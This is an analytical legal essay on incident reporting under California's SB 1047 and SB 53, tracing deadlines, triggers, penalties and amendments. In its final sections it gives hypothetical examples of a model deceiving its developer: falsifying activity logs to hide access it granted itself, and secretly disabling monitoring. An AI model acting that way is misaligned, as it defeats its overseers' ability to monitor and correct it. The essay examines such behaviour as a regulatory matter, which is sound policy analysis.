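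The GDPR is more lenient about missed deadlines. Organisations that notify late must give reasons for the delay, and the deadline applies only "where feasible", which allows for unavoidable delays. SB 1047 had no such provision, so a developer that needed 80 hours because an intruder had disabled its email would have broken the rule, even if the Attorney General chose not to act.

The US rule closest in wording to SB 1047 is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours. The period starts when the operator "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. As under SB 1047, the operator doesn't have to be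 certain, but it must actually hold the belief, while SB 1047 required only that the developer had learned facts that would justify it.

CIRCIA's deadline does not yet bind anyone. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 date Congress had set for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

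New York's Department of Financial Services starts the period later. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to report within 72 hours of "determining" that a cybersecurity incident has occurred. Determining sounds more like finishing an inquiry than having a well-founded suspicion. In the example, a firm could have argued that it determined nothing until the investigators finished on Friday, although the regulation also requires firms to report as promptly as possible.

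SB 1047's reasonable belief trigger resembles CIRCIA's most closely, but the resemblance does not establish that the bill's drafters copied it.

### What the report had to contain

SB 1047 set no form, list of questions or minimum level of detail for incident reports. A developer who read the duty to "report each artificial intelligence safety incident" literally might have tried to satisfy it with a one-sentence email saying that someone had gained access to the weights of one of its models on Monday. A court would probably have expected enough detail for the Attorney General to understand what had happened, but it would have had to decide for itself how much was enough.

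Other reporting systems are more specific about what a report must contain. *Notification of data breaches*, a guide from Greece's data protection authority (HDPA), lists what a GDPR notification must cover: the nature and scope of the breach, the categories of people affected, its cause and consequences, and the measures taken in response. CISA's newest form includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking or an insider, as Mascellino reports. Such questions let an agency compare reports and notice when several companies face the same attacker. Free-form letters from a few AI developers would have been much harder to compare.

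Under an earlier version of SB 1047, dated April 16, 2024, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division would have prescribed how developers reported, so the California Legislature did not need to settle the report's contents itself. In August the legislature removed the division from the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division's three most important responsibilities had moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Neither that agency nor the Attorney General received the power to prescribe how developers reported.

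The agency might have filled part of the gap. By 2027 it would have had to publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which could include more specific components of a developer's duties under section 22603. Incident reporting was one of those duties, so the guidance could arguably have included a model report form. But developers would only have had to "consider" the guidance, and one that considered the form and then wrote a shorter letter would not obviously have broken the law.

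The bill also did not require follow-up reports. In the example, the developer reports a suspected theft on Thursday and learns on Friday that the intruder has a usable copy. Section 22603(g) would not have required it to tell the Attorney General about the copy, or to correct the report if the theft had turned out to be a false alarm. The omission fits badly with a trigger that makes developers report early, when reports are most likely to be incomplete or wrong. New York's financial regulation and CIRCIA both require updates. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General's office would have had to call developers for updates, though most would surely have answered.

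SB 1047 would have set the same 72-hour deadline for every incident, from a contractor's old mistake to an attack in progress. A developer that saw its model attacking a power grid would have had strong reasons to call someone at once, but it would not have been legally late until the 72 hours ran out. Some later state laws set a 24-hour limit for the most urgent cases.

The bill would not have required the Attorney General to do anything in particular after receiving a report, such as investigate, acknowledge it, publish a summary or warn other agencies. The office could still have used its existing general powers to investigate and subpoena records, but it is a law office, not an emergency service. An urgent report would have been useful only if someone there had recognised its importance and called the people who could respond.

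Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more to do. In its April analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed publishing anonymized incident reports among the Frontier Model Division's tasks. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the division was also to issue guidance on which kinds of AI safety event would probably amount to a state of emergency. The final bill contained neither task.

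### Whether the reports would have stayed secret

California's Public Records Act requires state agencies to provide the documents they hold to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. SB 1047 created exemptions for two kinds of document that the Attorney General might obtain, the developer's safety and security protocol and the auditor's report, but not for incident reports.

It would have been difficult to interpret SB 1047 as exempting incident reports from public disclosure. California's constitution requires a law that limits public access to state records to include findings that explain why, and the Legislature made such findings only for unredacted protocols and auditors' reports. A developer that wanted to keep its incident report secret would therefore have had to rely on other laws.

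Several exemptions in California's Public Records Act might have kept incident reports confidential. One covers records of complaints to the Attorney General's office and of its investigations. A report that led to an investigation would have had a good chance of falling under this exemption, but a routine report that nobody followed up would have fitted less well. The Act also exempts legally privileged information, including trade secrets and information that officials receive in confidence. A more general exemption applies when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. It would probably have covered a description of how a thief got past a developer's defenses, or of a prompt that drew out instructions for a weapon.

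None of these would have guaranteed secrecy for the whole report. The state would have had to justify withholding it, and would usually have had to release the rest after removing the sensitive parts. A journalist might well have learned that an incident had occurred, roughly when, and which company was involved. Most exemptions also allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to, so the Attorney General could have chosen to release more.

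Companies that report under CIRCIA will have firmer protection. Congress exempted those reports from federal and state public records laws, and barred governments from using information obtained solely through them to take enforcement action against the company that reported. SB 1047 had no comparable limit on enforcement. A developer would have sent its report to the same official who could sue it, and that official could have used the report as evidence. Developers may therefore have had a reason to write as little as possible, which would have been easy because the bill did not specify what a report had to contain.

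Federal contracts might have kept some incidents from being reported to the Attorney General. Section 22603, which included the reporting duty, did not apply to a product or service to the extent that the section's requirements would "strictly conflict" with a developer's contract with the federal government. If a contract for a military system forbade the developer to discuss security failures with anyone outside the federal government, the developer could have cited the contract as a reason not to report a security failure in that system. The exception would not have covered a commercial service that used the same model.

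### Penalties for not reporting

The bill would have let only the Attorney General sue a developer for failing to report an incident. The main financial penalty in section 22606 was a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training. A court could have imposed up to 10 percent for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. The limits would have been $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. That was roughly the minimum cost for a newly trained model to fall under the bill.

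Each unreported incident would probably have been a separate violation, since the duty was to report "each" one. A developer that hid three incidents involving a $100 million model could have faced up to $70 million in penalties, if all three met the conditions for a penalty. The bill set no extra penalty for each day of delay. It also left some doubt about how to calculate the limit for a model made by fine-tuning a covered model. If a court had counted only the cost of the fine-tuning, which could be little more than $10 million, the limit for a first violation would have been about $1 million.

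These penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or that constituted an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". The violation also had to occur on or after January 1, 2026. If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have taken effect at the start of 2025, so for the first year developers would have had to report incidents but would not have faced a percentage penalty for failing to.

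A single injury or a modest loss of property would have been enough harm for a penalty, whereas a critical harm meant mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparable. The condition was still demanding, because the failure to report, and not just the incident, had to cause the harm.

Suppose the developer in the example reports two weeks late, and a month after the theft the intruder uses the model in an attack that injures 20 people. The theft contributed to the injuries, but to obtain a penalty for the late report, the Attorney General would have had to show that a report on the first Thursday would have prevented at least some of them, for example because the police would have traced the intruder or laboratories would have checked their orders more carefully. The developer would have answered that the bill did not require anyone to act on a report, so nobody could know whether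 an earlier one would have changed anything.

The same problem arises with theft. Stolen weights are presumably stolen property, but a missed report comes after the theft and cannot have caused it. The condition might have applied if the same intruder had then robbed another company that would have been warned and improved its defenses if the developer had reported the first theft.

The Attorney General would have had a stronger argument under the words about imminent risk. If a dangerous model has been stolen and the authorities could still act, failing to inform them arguably endangers the public even if no one is hurt. The developer could have objected that the thief is the danger and that its own silence merely failed to reduce it. A court would have had to decide whether a failure to warn can "constitute" a risk, and the instruction to construe the bill liberally would have favored the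 Attorney General. The argument would have been much weaker for a less urgent incident, such as a faulty safeguard that the developer had already repaired.

In the June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, court orders and damages required harm or an imminent threat, while the percentage penalty apparently did not. The August amendments applied this condition to the penalty instead. According to Calvin, this responded to concerns about "premature enforcement".

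The bill restricted some ways of avoiding payment. A developer could not have used its contracts to shift liability to customers in exchange for access to its model. If a group of companies had unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability, for instance by placing the model in a subsidiary with no money, a court could have held the related companies liable too.

### A late report that harmed no one

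Many late reports would have had no visible consequences. For example, if an engineer had taken model weights home and returned them a week later, and the developer had told the Attorney General after a month, the percentage penalty would almost certainly not have applied. Section 22606 offered other remedies that did not require harm, but most of them were poorly suited to this kind of violation.

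An injunction would have been useful while a report was still missing, because a judge could have used it to order the developer to file. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and described the bar as "high but reachable when truly necessary". Once the developer had filed, even late, a judge would have had nothing left to order except perhaps better procedures for the future.

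The Attorney General could also have asked for a declaration that the developer had broken the law. A declaration would not have required the developer to pay anything, but it would have put the violation on public record. It might also have affected the penalty for a later violation. If the harmless late report counted as a "first violation", a later violation that caused harm would have been a "subsequent violation", with a penalty limit of 30 percent instead of 10. Both terms more naturally refer only to violations that meet the harm condition, but the Attorney General could have argued otherwise.

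Damages compensate for a loss, and here there was none. Punitive damages require proof of malice, oppression or fraud under the Civil Code provision that the bill cited, and courts rarely award them where nobody has been injured. The Attorney General could have recovered legal fees, which might have exceeded a small fine in a long case against a large company. The list of remedies ended with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge probably would not have used those words to impose a fine, since the legislature had already specified when fines were available.

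California's Unfair Competition Law might have allowed a small penalty. It lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, including a breach of another law, and SB 1047 did not limit the application of other laws. A developer would have argued that the legislature had deliberately ruled out penalties for harmless violations. Even if the Attorney General had won, a single late report would have cost the developer at most $2,500, while every newly trained model covered by the bill would have cost more than $100 million to train.

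A developer deciding whether to report a doubtful incident would therefore have had little to fear from the fine for lateness if it was confident that no harm would follow. But it could not have been sure of that within 72 hours, because a stolen model may do damage years later. By then, the developer would have been in a far worse position for not reporting the incident. Someone injured in an attack could also have cited the missed deadline in a negligence suit, but would still have had to prove that a timely report would have made a difference.

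### How an unreported incident could have come to light

The Attorney General would have had to learn of a violation before seeking any of these remedies. Several of the bill's other duties would have made an incident harder to hide, though that was not their only purpose.

The safety and security protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would meet its obligations under the law, including the duty to report. A complete protocol would therefore have explained who assessed possible incidents, how quickly staff had to alert those assessors and who wrote to the Attorney General. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. If it told engineers to report suspected thefts to a named office within two hours, an engineer's message would have been good evidence of when the 72 hours began, and the absence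 of any message would have been evidence that the developer was not following its own rules.

The bill did not expressly require developers to keep a record of events they examined and decided not to report. A developer with a serious protocol would probably have kept one anyway. Without such a record, nobody could have checked whether the developer was applying the definition of an incident reasonably, because its decisions not to report would have been documented, at most, in private emails.

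From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance with all of section 22603 every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and would have had to list in its report any violations it found, including a failure to report an incident. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report and show the Attorney General the full version on request. It could have redacted trade secrets, legally confidential information and details that threatened public safety, but a missed deadline would seldom have qualified as any of these.

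An audit would have been a limited way to find incidents, because an auditor sees what a company has recorded. A theft that two people discussed only in person might leave no record.

A senior officer would have had to sign the annual statement of compliance and describe in it how they had checked that the company was complying. An officer who knew about an unreported incident would have had to admit the violation or sign a false statement. The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, and Calvin wrote that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply instead. The statement would have been due only while the model or a derivative was in commercial or public use, or available for it. A developer that had never released its model would have faced an audit but might not have had to sign a statement.

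Employees were probably the most likely source of information about a missed report. Section 22607 would have barred a developer from preventing an employee from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a suspected violation of section 22603, or from punishing the employee for doing so, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the information showed a violation. The protection also covered corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. For example, an engineer who found a theft that the developer then failed to report by the deadline could have told the state directly.

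Retaliation would in some ways have been easier to punish than the missed report. If it also violated the Labor Code, the developer would have faced that code's civil penalty of up to $10,000, without proof of public harm. A company that missed a deadline and then fired the person who complained might have been penalized only for the firing.

Developers would also have had to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Anyone who used it would have received a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors who were not themselves implicated would have seen the complaints at least once a quarter. The company would have had to keep the complaints and its responses for seven years. A complaint could have started the 72-hour deadline before the quarterly review. If it contained enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and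 the person who received it had a duty to pass them on, the developer would have learned those facts when that person read it. The company's own files would have shown the date.

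## How the reporting clause was drafted and disputed in 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), on February 7. That first text gave developers at most 72 hours to report an incident and had the same reasonable belief trigger as the final bill. The legislature kept both through ten rounds of amendments between March 20 and August 22 but changed most of the rest of the clause.

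| Version | Which events counted | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Any event on a list of four, including "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" | Frontier Model Division | "the most expedient time possible", and at most 72 hours |
| March 20 (probably) | As before, but theft of weights and failed controls counted only if the developer had not certified the model as safe | Frontier Model Division | As before |
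| April 16 | As before, but autonomous behavior counted only if it "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used" | Frontier Model Division | As before |
| June 5 | No change | Frontier Model Division | 72 hours |
| June 20 | Any listed event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | Frontier Model Division | 72 hours |
| August 19 | Same risk test | Attorney General | 72 hours |

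### Unsafe behavior and hazardous capabilities

The February bill treated every event on its list as an incident, whether or not it made a catastrophe more likely. Theft of a covered model's weights always counted. A model's autonomous behavior counted if it was sustained, unsafe and not requested by a user. The other two events were unauthorized use of a "hazardous capability" and critical failure of the controls that limited access to one. A hazardous capability was a model's capacity to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Those harms were much like the final bill's critical harms.

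The February bill was also strangely broad about who had to report. It required "a developer" to report each incident affecting "a covered model", and it defined a developer as anyone who created, owned or was otherwise responsible for an AI model of any size. Read literally, the bill would have required a small company that had trained its own modest chatbot to report a theft from OpenAI if it heard about one. This was probably unintended. On June 5 the legislature limited the duty to the developer of the covered model that the incident affected.

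By April 8, and most likely on March 20, the California Legislature had linked the definition of an incident to a safety certificate called a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Theft of a certified model's weights and failure of its controls no longer counted as incidents, presumably because a thief could do little harm with a model that lacked hazardous capabilities. Autonomous unsafe behavior and unauthorized use of a hazardous capability still counted for every covered model. This made sense because either one in a certified model would have been evidence that the certificate was wrong.

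The California Chamber of Commerce complained in April that the bill did not define "unsafe." Under the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), autonomous behavior counted as an incident only if it materially increased the risk that a hazardous capability would be used. The phrase "sustained sequence of unsafe" was gone by June 5, and the legislature probably removed it in the same April amendment. Removing it resolved the Chamber's complaint, whether or not the complaint was the reason for the change.

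The late April wording was narrower than the February wording in one way and wider in another. A model that gave users bad medical advice for a week might have counted as an incident in February but probably not in late April, since such advice has nothing to do with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. A model that switched off its own monitoring software in a single step might not have counted in February, because one step is not a sustained sequence, but it could have counted in late April if the step made dangerous use more likely.

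### The risk threshold of June 20

The words "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" first appear in amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed for its hearing on June 18. The legislature amended the bill two days later.

The committee said it removed "hazardous capability" from the bill because the text had alternated between that term and "critical harm", which it defined only by pointing to the definition of hazardous capability. The committee wanted to put everything in terms of a model's capability to cause or enable critical harms. It did not explain the word "demonstrably", or why an incident needed a general risk test.

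The committee most likely added the test to replace conditions it was removing. Until then, autonomous behavior had its own risk condition, which used the discarded term. The conditions for theft and failed controls depended on the safety certificate, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption", which the committee was abolishing. If the committee had deleted these conditions without replacing them, every action a covered model took without a user's request would have been a reportable incident.

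The exemption was removed partly because of a dispute over developers' duties before training. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that a developer had to decide whether a model was safe before training it, but could only find out by training and testing it. The committee agreed that this was confusing. It also thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models from the bill entirely, since the bill treated models above a certain size as risky. Removing the exemption helped bring the theft of any covered model within the definition of an incident, subject to the new risk test.

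That test changed what a developer should do when it did not know how dangerous its model was. If an intruder had copied the weights of a model that the developer had not finished testing, the April text would have required the developer to report the theft unless it had already certified the model. It could not properly certify a model whose dangers it was unable to rule out, so an unsure developer would have had to report. From June 20, the same uncertainty would have helped the developer argue against reporting.

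The spring versions also required a developer claiming the exemption to send the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its decision. The state therefore had the developer's reasoning on file before any incident. After June 20, the reporting clause no longer depended on this certificate.

The exemption had a serious weakness, though. If a developer certified a model in good faith but was wrong, a theft of the model's weights would fall outside the definition until someone noticed the mistake. The legislature had made such mistakes more likely on June 5, when it lowered the standard for the exemption from excluding the possibility of danger to "reasonable assurance", which the bill said did not mean full or practical certainty. The June 20 test avoided the problem because it applied to every covered model and was based on the risk at the time of the incident.

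The committee's amendments also narrowed the item on unauthorized use. Until June, the bill counted unauthorized use of a hazardous capability as a reportable incident, so a student who got a model to produce real weapons instructions, with no plan to use them, might have caused one. The committee limited the item to use "to cause or enable a critical harm", which probably would have excluded the student's use.

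The proposed text required developers to report incidents affecting covered model derivatives under their control, but its definition of an incident mentioned only covered models. The enrolled bill of September 3 (the final text prepared for the governor) included derivatives in all four items of the definition, so the California Legislature must have added them between June 20 and August 22. The Legislature also changed "enable" to "materially enable", probably on August 19, when it made the same change to the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

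### Other people's copies and the demand for speed

In the February version of the bill, the reporting duty applied no matter who held the affected copy of a model. This worried developers who release their weights, because strangers might run thousands of copies. On June 5 the California Legislature limited the duty to the developer's own covered model and to derivative versions "within the custody, control, or possession of the developer". The June 20 amendments shortened this to derivatives "controlled by the developer", and the final bill kept that wording.

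The stated reasons for these changes mostly concerned other duties. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that, after the Senate passed the bill, Wiener amended it to address industry groups' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed developers' control over models mainly in connection with the shutdown requirement, which open-source developers feared would force them to build a kill switch into every model. Its amendments excluded derivatives outside the developer's control from that requirement, and the reporting clause received the same limit without a separate explanation.

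Earlier drafts exempted "derivative models" from most of the bill's duties and defined the term to include unmodified copies. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee gave this as its reason for rewriting the bill to cover both models and their derivatives.

The June 5 amendments also removed the requirement that developers report "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", keeping only the 72 hours that had been the outer limit. California's data breach law uses the same phrase for notices to people whose personal information has been stolen, and the drafters may have borrowed it from there.

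The deletion mattered most for emergencies. A developer that waited two days to report an attack in progress would have struggled to defend the delay under the February text, but would have met the deadline in the final text. The legislature gave no reason for the change. It may have wanted a deadline that developers could follow without guessing what a court would call unreasonable, but a shorter limit for urgent cases would also have achieved that.

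### From the Frontier Model Division to the Attorney General

For most of the bill's history, reports would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, which the bill at first placed in the state's Department of Technology. The division was to publish anonymized reports, write guidance on AI emergencies, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It was also to appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency and how to respond.

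On June 20 the legislature moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a new five-member board. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the division was gaining the power to accredit auditors and change the computing thresholds, so it would help decide whom the law covered and how strictly it applied. The committee wanted more transparency and public participation in those decisions. Three of the board's seats were set aside, one each for the AI industry, the open-source community and academia.

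The June 20 amendments also seem to have removed the Frontier Model Division's power to decide how developers reported. Before those amendments, the official digest's summary of the reporting duty included the phrase "in a manner prescribed by the Frontier Model Division"; afterward, it did not. If the digests followed the text closely, the bill had no prescribed way to report for two months before the division itself was removed.

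The August 19 version of the bill replaced the Frontier Model Division with the Attorney General as the recipient of both incident reports and yearly statements of compliance, according to its digest. The Attorney General was a natural choice because the office was already responsible for enforcing the bill.

The change made reporting riskier for developers. In the spring versions, a developer would have sent its report to a division that could not sue it. This gave developers only limited protection, because the division was also supposed to tell the Attorney General about possible violations. But the division would have had other uses for a report, and a developer could reasonably have expected to discuss technical questions with it before facing legal ones.

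The last amendments, on August 22, left the digest's description of the duty the same apart from a comma.

### What supporters and opponents said about reporting

Very little of the public argument in 2024 was about incident reporting. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted three letters supporting the bill and two opposing it, and none of the quoted passages mentions reporting. Wiener's statement to the committee does not mention it either. The committee's synopsis covers risk assessments, audits, whistleblowers, data center customers and a public computing cluster, but not the 72-hour duty, which appears only at points 14 and 15 of a 26-point list of provisions. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee had summarized the duty in one sentence at the end of a paragraph about yearly certifications.

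The press emphasized other duties too. A summary on Tech Policy Press described the bill as requiring developers to demonstrate that their systems were safe, with extra duties for those that could not. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) covered guardrails against misuse, safety plans for the Attorney General and liability for harm.

The disputes in the committee papers were mainly about liability for other people's use of a model, certification before training, the shutdown requirement, and the effect on startups and open models. The committee's analysis printed only extracts from letters, so some groups may have said more about reporting than it shows. Several of the general objections also applied to the reporting clause, and the amendments addressed some of them better than others.

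The strongest objection to the clause was that it was vague. The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the committee that the bill contained "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements". The committee replied that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. That is a fair answer about risk assessments, but it does not help a developer decide whether a particular event is an incident. The legislature removed the undefined word "unsafe", then added "demonstrably" without defining it. It also kept the catch-all category of critical harm that Anthropic had asked it in July to delete. On the whole, the amendments reduced the number of events a developer might have to report but did not make those events much easier to identify.

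The objection about cost was weaker. The Chamber predicted "high compliance costs" and harm to startups. The committee answered that the bill's duties were "not onerous" and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Senator Scott Wiener had said from the beginning that startups with less powerful models would be exempt. This answer is convincing for reporting, because a company that can pay for such a training run can afford to report the theft of its model to the state. Judging a confusing event within three days would have been harder, and the amendments did not extend the deadline.

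The Chamber also complained of "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability". The criminal liability came from the certificates that developers had to sign under penalty of perjury. Incident reports never had to be signed that way, so only the civil penalty applied to the reporting clause. In February that penalty was a percentage of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and on June 5 the legislature based it on the cost of computing power instead. Together with the harm condition that the legislature added in August, this change largely met the objection.

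Open-weight developers got most of what they wanted. The Chamber argued that developers should not be held responsible for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and the June amendments released them from reporting on copies they did not control. The committee reassured the open-source community about the kill switch, but its analysis did not discuss who would report a dangerous incident involving a downloaded copy to the state.

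Supporters hardly argued for incident reporting specifically. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for "a clear and sensible governance framework", and Encode Justice called the bill's safeguards essential. The committee came closest to an argument for early warning when it quoted the Center for New American Security, a research institute, which warned that waiting for "concrete harms" before regulating would almost certainly mean regulating too late. The institute was writing about regulation in general, but its reasoning supports a duty to report near misses, since a state that hears only about disasters cannot act before they happen. It gives no reason to prefer 72 hours to one day or two weeks, and neither the committee's analysis nor the letters it printed defended that figure.

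Few people attacked the reporting clause, perhaps because a duty to report thefts and failures could not stop a company from training or releasing a model, and so threatened the industry far less than the rest of the bill did. Supporters therefore did not need to defend it. Newsom's veto message did not mention incident reporting either. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, summarized his objection as a concern about which models the bill covered.

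## California's replacement: critical safety incidents under SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help California find another approach. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it had a whole chapter on incident reporting, which hardly anyone had discussed in 2024.

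### What the working group recommended

The chapter uses the term "adverse event reporting", which comes from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report harm that appears after a drug or vaccine is in use. The group mainly argued that even well-designed safety rules cannot prevent every serious harm and regulators cannot list every danger in advance. If the state defines reportable events by their outcome, such as damage to life, property or finances, it can learn about dangers that nobody predicted.

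The group also expected reports to encourage companies to fix faults early and to help government and industry notice weaknesses that several systems share. It thought the cost would be modest compared with other kinds of regulation, because a company has to report only when something has happened.

Bommasani and colleagues made four recommendations:

- start with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, and revise it as reports come in;
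- require developers to report, and let users report voluntarily;
- share reports with agencies that have the expertise and authority to act on them, confidentially where necessary;
- use existing legal powers to deal with the problems that reports reveal.

The group favored starting with narrow criteria because overly broad ones in other fields had risked "drowning signal in noise". It intended the criteria to widen over time. It wanted agencies to review the reports often, and suggested that lawmakers consider letting the agencies widen the criteria themselves. It cited as a precedent California's data breach law, which the legislature has expanded several times as new threats appeared.

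The group also warned that reviewing reports takes money and staff. CISA's federal cyber incident program, for example, is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Another problem the group raised is that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as has happened with reactions to vaccines. It suggested pairing the reporting duty with incentives such as safe harbors, which protect those who report from some of the consequences.

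The chapter is unclear about near misses. It mentions them among the useful information that reporting systems in other fields collect, but it recommends starting with a defined set of "harms". People could therefore cite the report in support of either a duty limited to actual injuries or one meant to provide early warnings. The chapter does not recommend a deadline.

### How SB 53 changed between July and September 2025

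When the Senate passed SB 53 by a vote of 37–0 in May 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added an incident reporting duty in July and announced it on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations*. That version would have given developers 15 days to report incidents to the Attorney General.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, this version counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. Any deception a model used to get around its developer's controls also counted, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it. Loss of control counted if it caused death, injury or financial damage.

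The committee noted that New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, set a 72-hour deadline. It asked whether an effective response needed faster reports than SB 53 required, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to deal with an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to add a 24-hour deadline for alerting law enforcement or another suitable authority to urgent dangers. He also agreed to exempt reports from the public records law and to require yearly anonymized summaries.

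The July amendments also added a fifth kind of incident. A developer would have had to report the first time a model reached a danger threshold in the developer's own safety protocol, for instance by becoming able to give expert help with a biological weapon. The state would have learned about the dangerous ability before anyone had misused it.

The bill then became much narrower. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on September 11, lists the changes since July and says they were meant "to address opposition concerns". One change limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The legislature made that change between the July hearing and September 5, by which time it had also removed the fifth kind of incident.

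The September 5 amendments also replaced the Attorney General with Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, as the recipient of incident reports. *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis for the Assembly floor, still listed the Attorney General as the recipient three days earlier. The legislative analyses give no reason for the change. The committee's doubts about the Attorney General as an emergency contact may have contributed, as may the cost. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, had estimated that its work under the bill would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, which it could not pay for from its existing budget.

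Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The legislature did not add the correction period, but the final bill lets developers amend their reports, which addresses much of the complaint about incomplete facts. Anthropic supported SB 53, which has no catch-all category of harm like the one the company had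 criticized in SB 1047.

The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate approved the amended text 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Unlike SB 1047, it has no test based on the cost of training. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

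- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

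Under the items on weights and loss of control, an injury to one person is enough harm to make an incident reportable, but damage to property alone is not. If a thief used stolen weights to empty thousands of bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft under the item on weights, however large the losses.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. As in SB 1047, information publicly available elsewhere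 does not count. Lawful activities of the federal government and falls in the value of a company's shares are also excluded.

The second item leaves some doubt about how much harm it requires. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes only when the catastrophe happens, meaning that more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or the damage exceeds $1 billion. But the item refers only to "harm" and does not repeat those figures. If terrorists used a model's advice to make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, and it killed ten, the state could argue that the risk had partly materialized. A developer would answer that the legislature chose the figures deliberately, though a cautious company would report the incident anyway.

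The fourth item is the only one that does not require harm, but it has several conditions. An agent deceives its developer to defeat monitoring if, for example, it falsifies its activity log to hide that it has given itself access to other computers. The item would not apply if the agent lied only to a customer, or if it broke through the controls without deceiving anyone.

The exception for testing covers only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception. If a model secretly disables the monitoring during an ordinary programming test, the event can still count as a critical safety incident. The developer must then decide whether the behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This standard is close to the risk test in SB 1047 and almost as hard to apply, but unlike that test, it can cover behavior that only reveals an existing danger.

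### From discovery to the annual summary

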